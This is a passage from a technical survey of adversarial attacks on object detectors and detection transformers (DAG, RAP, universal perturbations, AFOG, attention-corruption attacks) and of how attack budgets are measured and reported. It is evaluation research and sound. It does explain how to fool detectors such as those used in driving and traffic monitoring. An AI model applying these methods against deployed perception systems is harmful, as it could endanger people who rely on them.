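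The choice of boxes in the first step matters because DAG computes its gradients for a fixed list of boxes, while Faster R-CNN proposes a new list once the image has changed. Xie and colleagues found that the detector could often classify the new boxes correctly even when the attack had made it misclassify all the old ones. They solved this by raising the NMS threshold in the detector's first stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which let more overlapping boxes through and increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. From these they kept every box that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class.

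With such a dense list, almost any new box lies within a few pixels of one on which the attack has already fooled the detector, and the detector usually makes the same error on the new box. mAP under attack fell steadily as the list became denser, but the attack also needed more iterations.

Xie and colleagues tested DAG against Faster R-CNN on the VOC 2007 test set, with two base networks (ZFNet and the larger VGG-16) and two training sets. The scores they report are presumably mAP@50, the usual measure for VOC.

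| Base network and training data | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each perturbation. This keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. The shuffled perturbations lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the damage came from the pattern and not the amount of noise.

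The perturbations were also very small. Xie and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per pixel, taking the three colour channels together, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the four detectors ranged from 0.0015 to 0.0027, or about 0.4 to 0.7 brightness levels. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels would give 0.054 on the same measure, at least 20 times as much. Many of DAG's changes must be smaller than half a level, so saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase them.

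DAG stops once the detector misclassifies the targeted boxes, rather than at a fixed ε, so two images attacked with the same settings can end up with perturbations of different sizes. On average, the attack took 47 iterations on the smaller detector trained on VOC 2007 and 41 on the larger one, and it failed to finish within the 150-iteration limit on fewer than 1 percent of images. Each iteration changes a pixel by at most 0.5 levels, so the total change is only guaranteed to stay within 75 levels, though the largest change in Chow and colleagues' comparison was about 6.

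A DAG score measures how little change is enough to fool a detector, so it doesn't correspond to any one point on a degradation curve. PGD scores instead measure how much damage a given budget allows. To include DAG in a budget sweep, an evaluator has to add a projection step and should report that it was added.

### When the classification and localisation gradients conflict

DAG uses only class scores, but an attacker could also raise the localisation loss, either alone or together with the classification loss. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) studied these options on an SSD detector trained on VOC.

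Zhang and Wang first took a single signed step at a budget of 8 and looked at the detector's predictions before NMS. Raising the classification loss made the labels less accurate and also moved the boxes away from the objects. Raising the localisation loss also harmed both the labels and the boxes. They explained that the detector's classification and localisation branches share most of their layers, so a change that disrupts the shared layers affects both outputs.

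At the same budget, mAP@50 fell from 72.1 on clean images to 1.5 under the classification attack and 0.0 under the localisation attack. The second result is surprising because mAP@50 tolerates somewhat misplaced boxes. The localisation attack must have moved the boxes a long way, damaged their labels, or both.

Since each attack works so well alone, one might expect their sum to work even better. Zhang and Wang compared the two gradients pixel by pixel and found two obstacles. The gradients differed in size, so the larger one can dominate the sum, and at many pixels they pointed in opposite directions. The following made-up numbers show what happens when PGD takes the sign of the sum:

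| Pixel | Classification gradient | Localisation gradient | Sum | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | Raises both losses |
| B | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Raises classification loss, lowers localisation loss |
| C | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | Lowers classification loss, raises localisation loss |

At pixels B and C, the step raises one loss but lowers the other, which cancels part of the gain. An attack on one loss alone would never involve this trade-off, although it might happen to lower the other loss.

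The evidence that this conflict weakens attacks is indirect, because it comes from adversarial training. For every training image, Zhang and Wang computed one perturbation from each loss and kept whichever raised the total loss more. The resulting detector was more robust than one they trained on attacks against the total loss. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) similarly reports that training on attacks against the total loss worked no better than training on attacks against the classification loss alone, and sometimes worse.

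The conflict between the classification and localisation losses seems to matter little for undefended detectors at a budget of 8. TOG's untargeted attack, which raises the whole training loss, still reduced a similar SSD's mAP@50 to almost zero. Any difference between the losses is more likely to appear at smaller budgets or on detectors that resist attack. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the classification and localisation attacks separately and keeping the more damaging result for each image, though this takes twice the compute.

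The better loss to target also depends on the detector. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the classification attack was stronger on all four adversarially trained detectors, while the localisation attack was slightly stronger on the undefended SSD, reducing its score to 0.0, compared with 1.5 under the classification attack. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) also found that classification was more vulnerable than localisation, in a comparison that mainly concerned adversarially trained detectors.

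Detectors with an objectness output have a third loss gradient, in addition to those for classification and localisation. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) compared perturbations computed from each of YOLOv4's three losses. The objectness perturbations partly resembled the other two kinds, but the classification and localisation perturbations had nothing in common with each other. In Zhang and Wang's work on SSD, those two overlapped to some extent. The 2022 paper argues that attacks on detectors should include the objectness loss, which most earlier work had left out.

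### Attacking the region proposals

In a two-stage detector, the attacker can also target the first stage, since the second has nothing useful to classify if the proposed regions miss the objects. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of this kind, usually known as RAP. One of its two losses lowers the objectness scores of proposals that cover a real object, and the other distorts their shapes by pushing the predicted box adjustments towards an absurdly large value of 100,000. RAP takes up to 210 steps and replaces ε with a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels. On 3,000 COCO images, it lowered the mAP@50 of a Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it only to 58.7. The two losses may also have the imbalance that Zhang and Wang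 described. As the formulas stand, the slope of the shape loss is about 200,000 for each box adjustment, while the slope of the objectness loss is at most 1 for each raw score. The shape loss may therefore determine nearly the whole direction of the attack. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on SSD, RAP left an mAP@50 of 6.6, compared with 0.3 for DAG. SSD has no proposal stage, so they had to use an adapted version of RAP.

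### One pattern for every image

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which DAG and RAP took from one minute to more than ten minutes per image, while a traffic-monitoring detector must process at least ten images per second. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every image, without further access to the detector.

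To find the pattern, the attacker maximises the average loss over a set of N training images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, θ, yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This formula has a single δ for all images, whereas an image-specific attack has a separate one for each. The computation is otherwise much like PGD. The attacker goes through the training images, adds a small step from each image's gradient to the shared δ, and projects δ back into the budget.

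A universal perturbation cannot beat the best image-specific ones at the same budget, because an image-specific attacker could use the universal pattern on every image and will usually find something better for at least some of them. For example, brightening a given pixel might raise the loss in 550 of 1,000 training images, while darkening it raises the loss in the other 450. The universal pattern would brighten the pixel, which works against the attack in those 450 images. Objects also appear in different places in each image, so the pattern can't concentrate on their outlines.

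*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) compared universal perturbations with DAG, an image-specific attack, on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image. DAG did more damage when it used the gradients of the network under attack. When DAG's perturbations came from a different network, the universal ones did more damage, even those computed without any training images. The advantage of an image-specific attack therefore depends partly on access to the gradients of the network it targets.

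Nguyen and colleagues describe G-UAP, a universal version of the attack on region proposals. It lowers the first stage's scores for objects and raises its scores for background, so the detector overlooks the objects. An attacker can also start from a universal pattern and refine it for a particular image, which recovers some of the strength lost by using one pattern for all images.

Studies of universal attacks don't always report mAP. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) used two measures called "blind degree". Image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a confidence threshold, and instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. A lower blind degree means a more successful attack. Both measures include incorrect detections,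 so an attack that made the detector label every car as a bird could leave them unchanged.

*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) tested universal perturbations with a budget of 8 on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in a system that tracks vehicles through video. The perturbations were generally weaker than image-specific attacks but still substantially reduced tracking accuracy, a score based on missed objects, false objects and confused identities. Most of the false objects were birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4. A driving system that tracks only vehicles can often filter these out, which makes the attack less effective. *Adversarial Tracking* suggests training universal perturbations with a targeted loss, so that the false objects belong to classes the system does not ignore.

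## Attacking detection transformers

TOG's vanishing attack, DAG and RAP rely on objectness scores or region proposals for a dense set of boxes. Detection transformers mostly lack objectness scores, region proposals, anchors and NMS. An attacker with access to the gradients can still raise the classification and localisation losses, or attack the attention layers the design depends on.

### Queries, matching and attention

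DETR uses a convolutional network, the backbone, to turn the image into a grid of features, then flattens the grid into S tokens, one for each grid location. An encoder updates the tokens through a stack of attention layers (six in DETR-R50, the version with a ResNet-50 backbone). The object queries in the decoder then read from the updated tokens and output the detections.

One-to-one matching helps the attacker because it trains the network to report each object through a single query, so there should be few near-copies to replace a box that the attack has suppressed. But to compute the training loss on an attacked image, the attacker has to pair the queries with the real objects again, always using the assignment with the lowest matching cost. If the attack ruins one query's box around a dog while another query fits the dog fairly well, the pairing can switch to the second query, which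 limits how far the loss rises. Gradients don't capture this switch, just as they don't capture the jumps that NMS causes.

Attention lets each location collect information from the others. An encoder layer multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V (these queries are separate from the decoder's object queries). Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, write the rest of the computation as

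Z = QKᵀ / √d_h

A = softmax(Z)

O = AV

where d_h is the length of each query and key vector. The score Z_ts measures how relevant location s is to location t. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for location t is then the average of all the value vectors, using those weights. For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" that have their own matrices.

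This comparison of every location with every other becomes expensive for large grids, because the cost grows with the square of S. Deformable DETR and its successors, including a detector called DINO, use deformable attention instead:

output for q = Σₖ A_qk · x(p_q + Δp_qk)

Each query q has a reference point p_q in the image. A linear layer computes K offsets Δp_qk and K scores from the query's features, and a softmax turns the scores into weights A_qk. The attention layer then uses these weights to average the features x at the K offset positions. K is much smaller than S, and the layer never compares a query with a key.

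Some attacks on attention work only on the original detection transformer design. Attention-Fool, for example, places a visible patch on the image and optimises it until nearly all locations direct most of their attention weight to the token under the patch. With deformable attention, each query attends to only a few positions of its own, so no single token can dominate all the queries.

### Standard attacks on DETR

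Standard attacks can damage DETR. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran FGSM, PGD and C&W on four versions of it, using only the classification loss. The versions have a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone, with or without DC5, a change that makes the feature grid finer. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant c times a term that measures how far the detector is from making the error the attacker wants.

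Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack for DETR. It takes one small gradient step, then runs a version of C&W that adds the localisation losses and uses the predictions of every decoder layer, not just the last. The table gives mAP for two of the four models on the 5,000 COCO validation images.

| Attack | DETR-R50 | DETR-R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 32.7 | 35.4 |
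| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| PGD, step 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| C&W, c = 5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Attack on all decoder layers | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The paper uses ε for the budget in FGSM but for the step size in PGD, where a separate limit of 10/255 (about 0.039) caps the total change. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changes pixel values by about 25 brightness levels, yet does less damage than PGD, which changes them by at most 10. A PGD step of 0.1 is wider than the whole permitted range, from −0.039 to 0.039, so every step moves a pixel value to one edge of that range.

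The attack on all decoder layers was stronger than PGD on the two DC5 models but not on the other two, and on the driving dataset KITTI it was weaker than PGD on all four. It has no L∞ limit, and Nazeri and colleagues judged its perturbations less visible than PGD's by looking at sample images, so its scores can't be placed on a curve of mAP against attack budget.

According to Jayasundara and colleagues, attacks built for convolutional detectors are much less effective on detection transformers. Most of the figures supporting this claim come from perturbations computed on a different model. When PGD used DETR's own gradients, it cut the score by more than three quarters, with no adaptation other than the choice of loss.

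A weak attack can easily make a detection transformer look more robust than it is. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD, an attack designed for black-box use, on 500 COCO images using DETR-R50's own gradients. At a limit of 10 brightness levels, the detector lost only 8 percent of its mAP, the smallest white-box loss among the seven models they compared. They suggested that newer detectors may be more robust. But at the same limit, Nazeri and colleagues' PGD attack reduced the mAP of the same type of detector by about 80 percent.

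### AFOG's weighting map

AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues, also raises a detection loss but learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. It splits the perturbation into two arrays, a pattern P and a weighting map W (which the paper calls an attention map, although it is not part of the detector). The attacked image is

x_adv = Π( x + W ⊙ P )

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry and Π projects the result back into the budget. The attack has five parts:

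1. Run the detector on the clean image and, if there are no human labels, treat its detections as correct.
2. Set every entry of W to 1 and every entry of P to a random number within the budget.
3. Build the attacked image and compute the box loss plus the class loss.
4. Move P by a signed gradient step, as in PGD, and move W by a step along its normalised gradient.
5. Repeat the last two parts for ten iterations.

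The AFOG paper's equations add the gradients in the fourth part, while its pseudocode subtracts them, so anyone who reimplements the attack should check that the detection loss rises.

If P is 4 brightness levels at some pixel, a weight of 1.5 raises the change to 6 levels and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 2. The map cannot change a pixel by more than the budget. With a budget of 8, a P of 8 and a weight of 1.5 would give a change of 12, which the projection reduces to 8. The map can only help by changing important pixels faster and limiting the change to others.

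AFOG also changes the rest of the picture. At a budget of about 8 levels, it changed roughly 97 percent of pixels on most models, by a little over 4 levels on average. The weights tended to rise first on the main objects and later around them, sometimes in unexpected places such as the sky above a boat.

Yahn and colleagues also ran the attack without the map. Measured by the relative difference in attacked mAP, including the map improved the attack by 15.1 percent on average over the twelve models and by 30.6 percent on the best one, InternImage. InternImage scored 7.3 with the map, so it probably scored around 10 without it, compared with 56.9 on clean images. Ordinary gradient steps on the detection loss therefore cause most of the drop in mAP.

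AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. On VOC, it reduced YOLOv3's score to 2.28, while TOG reduced it to 0.56, but AFOG lowered the scores of SSD and Faster R-CNN slightly more than TOG did.

The attack's running time depends heavily on the model. Ten iterations took about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR-R50 and 54 seconds on EVA, which has over a billion parameters. Attacking 5,000 images on EVA at a single attack budget therefore takes more than three days on one GPU.

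When AFOG failed, it usually left the main subject of the picture, often a person, intact. Yahn and colleagues looked at the attention weights in DETR's last encoder layer to see why. In a successful attack on a picture of an elephant, most of the attention weight from a point on the animal was initially on the rest of the elephant, but this link had disappeared by the eighth iteration. In the failed attacks they examined, the link survived, and the weighting map also emphasized the wrong pixels, for instance by missing a fire hydrant completely.

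### Corrupting the encoder's attention

Jayasundara and colleagues designed their attack to disrupt the structure of the encoder's attention, which AFOG does only as a side effect. Their attack uses no detection loss. They run the detector on the clean image and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.5. Every token whose location falls inside one of those boxes becomes a target. For each target token and each head, they compute a corrupted version of the token's row of scores in Z and keep it fixed during the attack. PGD then changes the pixels to reduce the mean squared difference between the real scores and the corrupted ones.

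They tried four corrupted patterns:

- **Dispersion** sets all the scores to 0, so the token gives equal weight to every location.
- **Re-ranking** replaces each score z with the row's maximum minus z, which reverses the order.
- **Permutation** shuffles the scores at random among the locations.
- **Peak-suppression** gives the highest score to the location that had the lowest, and sets all the others to the row's minimum.

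The following table applies them to a row with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with one possible shuffle for permutation.

| Pattern | Target scores | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| Permutation | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0.09, 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 |
| Peak-suppression | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 |

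If dispersion succeeds completely in an attention head, every target token receives the same average of all the head's value vectors, so a token on a dog and a token on a car get identical context from that head.

The attack works on the scores before the softmax because the softmax weakens the gradient. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.001 for a weight of 0.001, and most weights in a row with hundreds of locations are tiny. The softmax therefore shrinks the gradient unevenly, and a few locations with large weights probably determine the PGD step. An equal reduction everywhere would not affect the step, since PGD uses only the sign of the final gradient. On DETR-R50, dispersion left a COCO mAP of 0.97 when the attack compared scores and 7.96 when it compared weights. Re-ranking left 1.28 and 7.45, respectively.

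The method is the same for deformable attention, except that each row has only K scores. The attack corrupts the weights of the sampled positions and does not directly target the positions.

All the main experiments used a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps on the COCO validation set. The table gives mAP for each pattern and for a control that used random noise of the same size. The DINO model has a Swin-L backbone.

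| Model | Clean | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak-suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

Dispersion was the best pattern on DETR but only the third best on DINO. This may be because DINO's deformable attention limits each query to a selected set of positions. Equal weights then average features that were mostly relevant already, while in DETR they average features from the entire image.

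The choice of encoder layer matters less than one might expect. Jayasundara and colleagues used dispersion to attack each of DETR-R50's six encoder layers separately, and the resulting scores ranged from 0.97 for the last layer to 7.36 for the third. Attacking all six together gave a score of 1.03, so it was no more effective than attacking the last layer alone.

They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, since four very different patterns all destroy detection. The evidence does not fully establish this, because the perturbation can change the attention scores only by changing the backbone's output features, and the value vectors depend on those same features. The noise control rules out the amount of noise as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of corrupted attention from that of corrupted features. A better control would use the same PGD settings to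 distort the encoder's input features directly, without any target for the attention.

### Comparing the two attacks

Jayasundara and colleagues compared their attack with AFOG on eight models, using dispersion throughout. The table also includes AFOG's vanishing version, which they left out but Yahn and colleagues had tested on the same models. All scores are COCO mAP at a budget of about 8/255 and ten steps. The last six models are versions of DINO with different backbones.

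| Model | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Attention attack, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

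The attention attack was stronger than ordinary AFOG on seven models and slightly weaker on ConvNeXt. Its lead was clear on the two DETR models. On all six DINO models, however, AFOG's vanishing version did more damage than dispersion.

The best result on Swin-L, 1.44 with re-ranking, beats the vanishing version's 2.4. But Jayasundara and colleagues tried four attention patterns on this model, and their main comparison puts the best of the four against a single version of AFOG. An evaluator looking for the worst case should run the vanishing attack and several attention patterns, and keep the lowest score.

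That main comparison also lists ten older attacks, which left DETR-R50 with scores between 6.0 and 34.9. Jayasundara and colleagues copied these figures from the AFOG paper, which had collected them from other publications. Where the table gives a budget, it ranges from 10 to 20 brightness levels, and the number of steps ranges from 10 to more than 3,000. Only the comparison with AFOG uses the same budget and number of steps for both attacks. The table lists seven of the ten older attacks as surrogate attacks, including DAG, which left a score of 28.6. DAG's score therefore measures how well its perturbations carry over to DETR, rather than how well it could work with DETR's gradients.

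Jayasundara and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of steps separately on DETR-R50. The attention attack was stronger than AFOG at every budget and step count tested. With a budget of 2 brightness levels, it left a lower mAP than AFOG did with 8. DETR-R50 therefore scored below about 4 after a change that a careful viewer would struggle to see.

Five steps at the full budget also beat AFOG's ten. Five steps of 2 levels can change a pixel value by at most 10 levels, but a pixel whose random start is at one end of the allowed range would need 16 to reach the other end. The attack therefore did not need to use the full budget at every pixel.

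### Transfer between detection transformers

Nazeri and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on one DETR model also worked on the others. They define the transfer rate as the drop in mAP on the new model divided by the drop on the original one. PGD perturbations from DETR-R50 had transfer rates of 106 to 109 percent on the other three DETR models and 54.8 percent on Faster R-CNN.

The rate can exceed 100 percent because the new model may start from a higher clean score. PGD lowered DETR-R50 by 32.5 points, from 42.0 to 9.5. A rate of 109.3 percent on DETR-R101-DC5 corresponds to a drop of 35.5 points, from 44.9 to 9.4. DETR-R101-DC5 scored 9.0 when Nazeri and colleagues computed the perturbations on it directly. An attacker who has one DETR model can thus damage closely related models almost as much as that model.

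The transfer rate is less useful for comparing attacks because it is relative to the drop on the source model. Nazeri and colleagues concluded that FGSM transfers best between different types of detector, and its perturbations from DETR-R50 did have a higher rate on Faster R-CNN than PGD's, at 66.9 percent. But FGSM had lowered DETR-R50 by only 12.7 points, so its rate corresponds to a drop of about 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN, compared with almost 18 for PGD.

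Differences in clean accuracy also distort the transfer rate. On KITTI, PGD's transfer rate from DETR-R50 to Faster R-CNN was 77.6 percent. Faster R-CNN had a higher clean mAP (55.3, compared with 37.8), so it lost about 47 percent of its mAP while DETR-R50 lost 88 percent.

Transfer is weaker between DETR and DINO, which use different kinds of attention. Jayasundara and colleagues computed perturbations on DETR-R50 and tested them on DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. AFOG lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 17.81, and the attention attack lowered it to 12.19. When they computed perturbations on DINO and tested them on DETR, AFOG lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 13.20, and the attention attack lowered it to 12.35. Because the two models have the same type of backbone, some of this transfer may come from the backbone rather than the attention layers.

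### RT-DETR and open-vocabulary detectors

Neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues tested RT-DETR, a detection transformer built for real-time use, and there seem to be no white-box results for it at a stated pixel budget. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, compared it with YOLO11 on APRICOT, a dataset of images with adversarial patches. RT-DETR kept more correct detections (1,417 against 1,052) but made more classification errors (406 against 123). A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so we can't predict from these results how RT-DETR would respond to small changes across the whole image.

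The evidence is also thin for open-vocabulary detectors, which take the names of the wanted classes as text instead of using a fixed list. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes a benchmark of 61 detectors under white-box BIM and PGD attacks. It names two open-vocabulary models, GLIP and MM Grounding DINO, among the few that combined high clean accuracy with relatively good robustness, provided they had large backbones. But the paper later says there was not enough computing power to attack MM Grounding DINO, so only the GLIP result is usable. The benchmark ran the same generic attacks on every model, and the paper acknowledges that these may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

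Nguyen and colleagues also attacked GLIP with EBAD, using the model's own gradients, and its mAP fell by 14.9 percent. They measured a smaller loss of 8 percent for DETR-R50, but stronger attacks reduced that model's mAP almost to zero.

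## Setting the budget

The attacks on detection transformers had budgets written as 0.03, 8/255 and 10 brightness levels. On a 255-level scale, these limits are similar, at about 7.7, 8 and 10 levels. Other papers give budgets of 2, 3 or 70, which are measured in a different norm. To compare two attacked mAP scores, a reader needs to know the norm, the pixel scale, the image size and whether the limit applies to each step or to the finished image.

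### Norms and pixel scales

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a colour pixel has three such values. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that the attack changes. If an attack on a greyscale image changes one pixel by 3 levels, another by 4 and no others, the L∞ norm is 4, the L2 norm is 5 and the L0 norm is 2.

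An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 budget allows changes of any size to a few pixels. An L2 budget allows either large changes in a few places or small ones everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues list the constraints of 15 attacks that can change the whole image. Seven use L∞ alone, and four use L2, L0 or a choice of norms. Two limit a signal-to-noise ratio, and the list gives no constraint for the other two.

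Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most detector code divides them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. L∞ budgets convert as follows:

| Brightness levels | Written as a fraction | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 4/255 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 16/255 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 32/255 | 0.125 |

L2 norms convert by the same factor of 255, and L0 norms don't change. Many detectors also standardise the image by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 58 levels. If the attack code applies a budget of 0.031 after this step, it allows a change of only 1.8 levels, and the detector will look more robust than it is.

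### L2 budgets and image size

An L2 norm adds up changes over the whole image, so the same budget is stricter on a larger image. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 values, whose square root is about 520. An L2 budget of 3 on the 0–1 scale therefore allows a root-mean-square change of 3/520, or about 1.5 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale.

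| Image size | Root-mean-square change at L2 = 3 | L2 norm if every value moves by 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 | 1.5 levels | 16.3 |
| 640 × 640 | 0.69 levels | 34.8 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 0.43 levels | 55.6 |

The last column gives the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. There is no useful conversion from L2 back to L∞. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3 could use all of it to turn three pixels from black to white, which changes nine values by 1 each and gives an L2 norm of √9 = 3.

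The choice of norm sometimes follows from the method under test. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) presents an SSD whose layers limit how far the class scores can move for a given L2 change in the image, so it measures robustness with L2 budgets. Its example images use a budget of 2, which on a 300 by 300 image is a root-mean-square change of about one level.

Some authors divide the norm by the image size without making this clear. *Out-of-the-box* (2025), a paper on black-box attacks, gives one limit as "L2 ≤ 4/255". Taken literally, an attacker who changed a single pixel value by 4 levels could change nothing else, yet one attack under this limit changed 99 percent of the pixels on average. The limit is presumably a root-mean-square change of 4 levels. The paper's L0 limit of 0.005 must likewise be a share of the pixels, which would be 450 pixels in a 300 by 300 image.

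### One symbol for several limits

The symbol ε causes more trouble than the norms do. Winter and colleagues examined how recent attacks on detectors use it and measured the resulting perturbations on the VOC 2007 test set. EBAD and CAA are mislabelling attacks, OSFD distorts a detector's internal features, and Phantom Sponges adds one universal pattern that creates false objects.

| Attack and setting | What ε controls | Average L∞ in levels |
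|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | Total change in the finished image | 10.0 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | Change in each step | 43.5 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | Change in each step | 56.1 |
| OSFD, ε = 5 | Nominally the L∞ norm | 7.0 |
| Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 | The L2 norm | 90.0 |

OSFD's L∞ norm was 7.0 with a standard deviation of zero, so the gap between 5 and 7 is systematic and not an occasional rounding error. Nazeri and colleagues use ε for PGD's step size, which is similar to its use in CAA.

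A comparison at "equal ε" can be unfair without anyone noticing. At ε = 10, CAA reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP@50 to 8.7, and EBAD reduced it to 28.9. CAA looks much stronger, but its perturbations were more than four times as large as EBAD's by L∞ norm. They were only about 14 percent larger by L2 norm, so the comparison is less unfair than the L∞ figures suggest.

The remedy is to measure the largest change in the finished image and report it next to the setting. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which covers attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, does this for a budget of 8/255. The largest change was 0.0314, which equals 8/255 after rounding, for every combination of model and dataset. This confirms that the attacks used the full budget and did not exceed it.

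### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

A norm measures how far the numbers moved, and researchers often want to know how different the picture looks. Three measures are common.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the mean squared error (MSE) with the largest possible pixel value:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less distortion. If every pixel value moves by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. Doubling the change to 16 levels lowers the PSNR to 24 dB. PSNR is another way of writing the root-mean-square change, so it does not show where the changes are.

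Definitions of PSNR also vary. Nguyen and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of pixels instead of the number of pixel values, which is three times as large in a colour image. Their formula gives 25.3 dB for the same change of 8 levels. It also uses the image's brightest value instead of 255, which lowers the result by another 6 dB if that value is 128.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images:

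SSIM = luminance × contrast × structure

The luminance term in SSIM compares the images' average pixel values, the contrast term compares their standard deviations, and the structure term measures how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and the score falls as the images become less similar.

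Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on the image content under the noise. Suppose an attack adds random changes of plus or minus 8 levels to a patch of clear sky whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 2. With the usual constants, SSIM in that patch is about 0.51. In a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise gives 0.98.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference. Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS because earlier research found that it matches human judgements better than the traditional norms. One possible weakness is that an attack that distorts a detector's features could also distort those of the LPIPS network, raising the score more than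 the visible change justifies.

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) adds CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour differences. The paper takes the L2 norm of these differences over all pixels, so the result depends on image size, as an ordinary L2 budget does.

### How visible the common budgets are

Measurements from different fields give similar scores for the same L∞ budget. The following table combines EBAD's results on VOC with results from the work on attacking vision-language models and from *RAID* (2025), which attacks detectors of AI-generated images.

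| L∞ budget in levels | Source of the images | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Vision-language models | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 8 | RAID | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 10 | EBAD | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 16 | RAID | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 30 | EBAD | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 32 | RAID | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 50 | EBAD | 0.37 | 0.62 |

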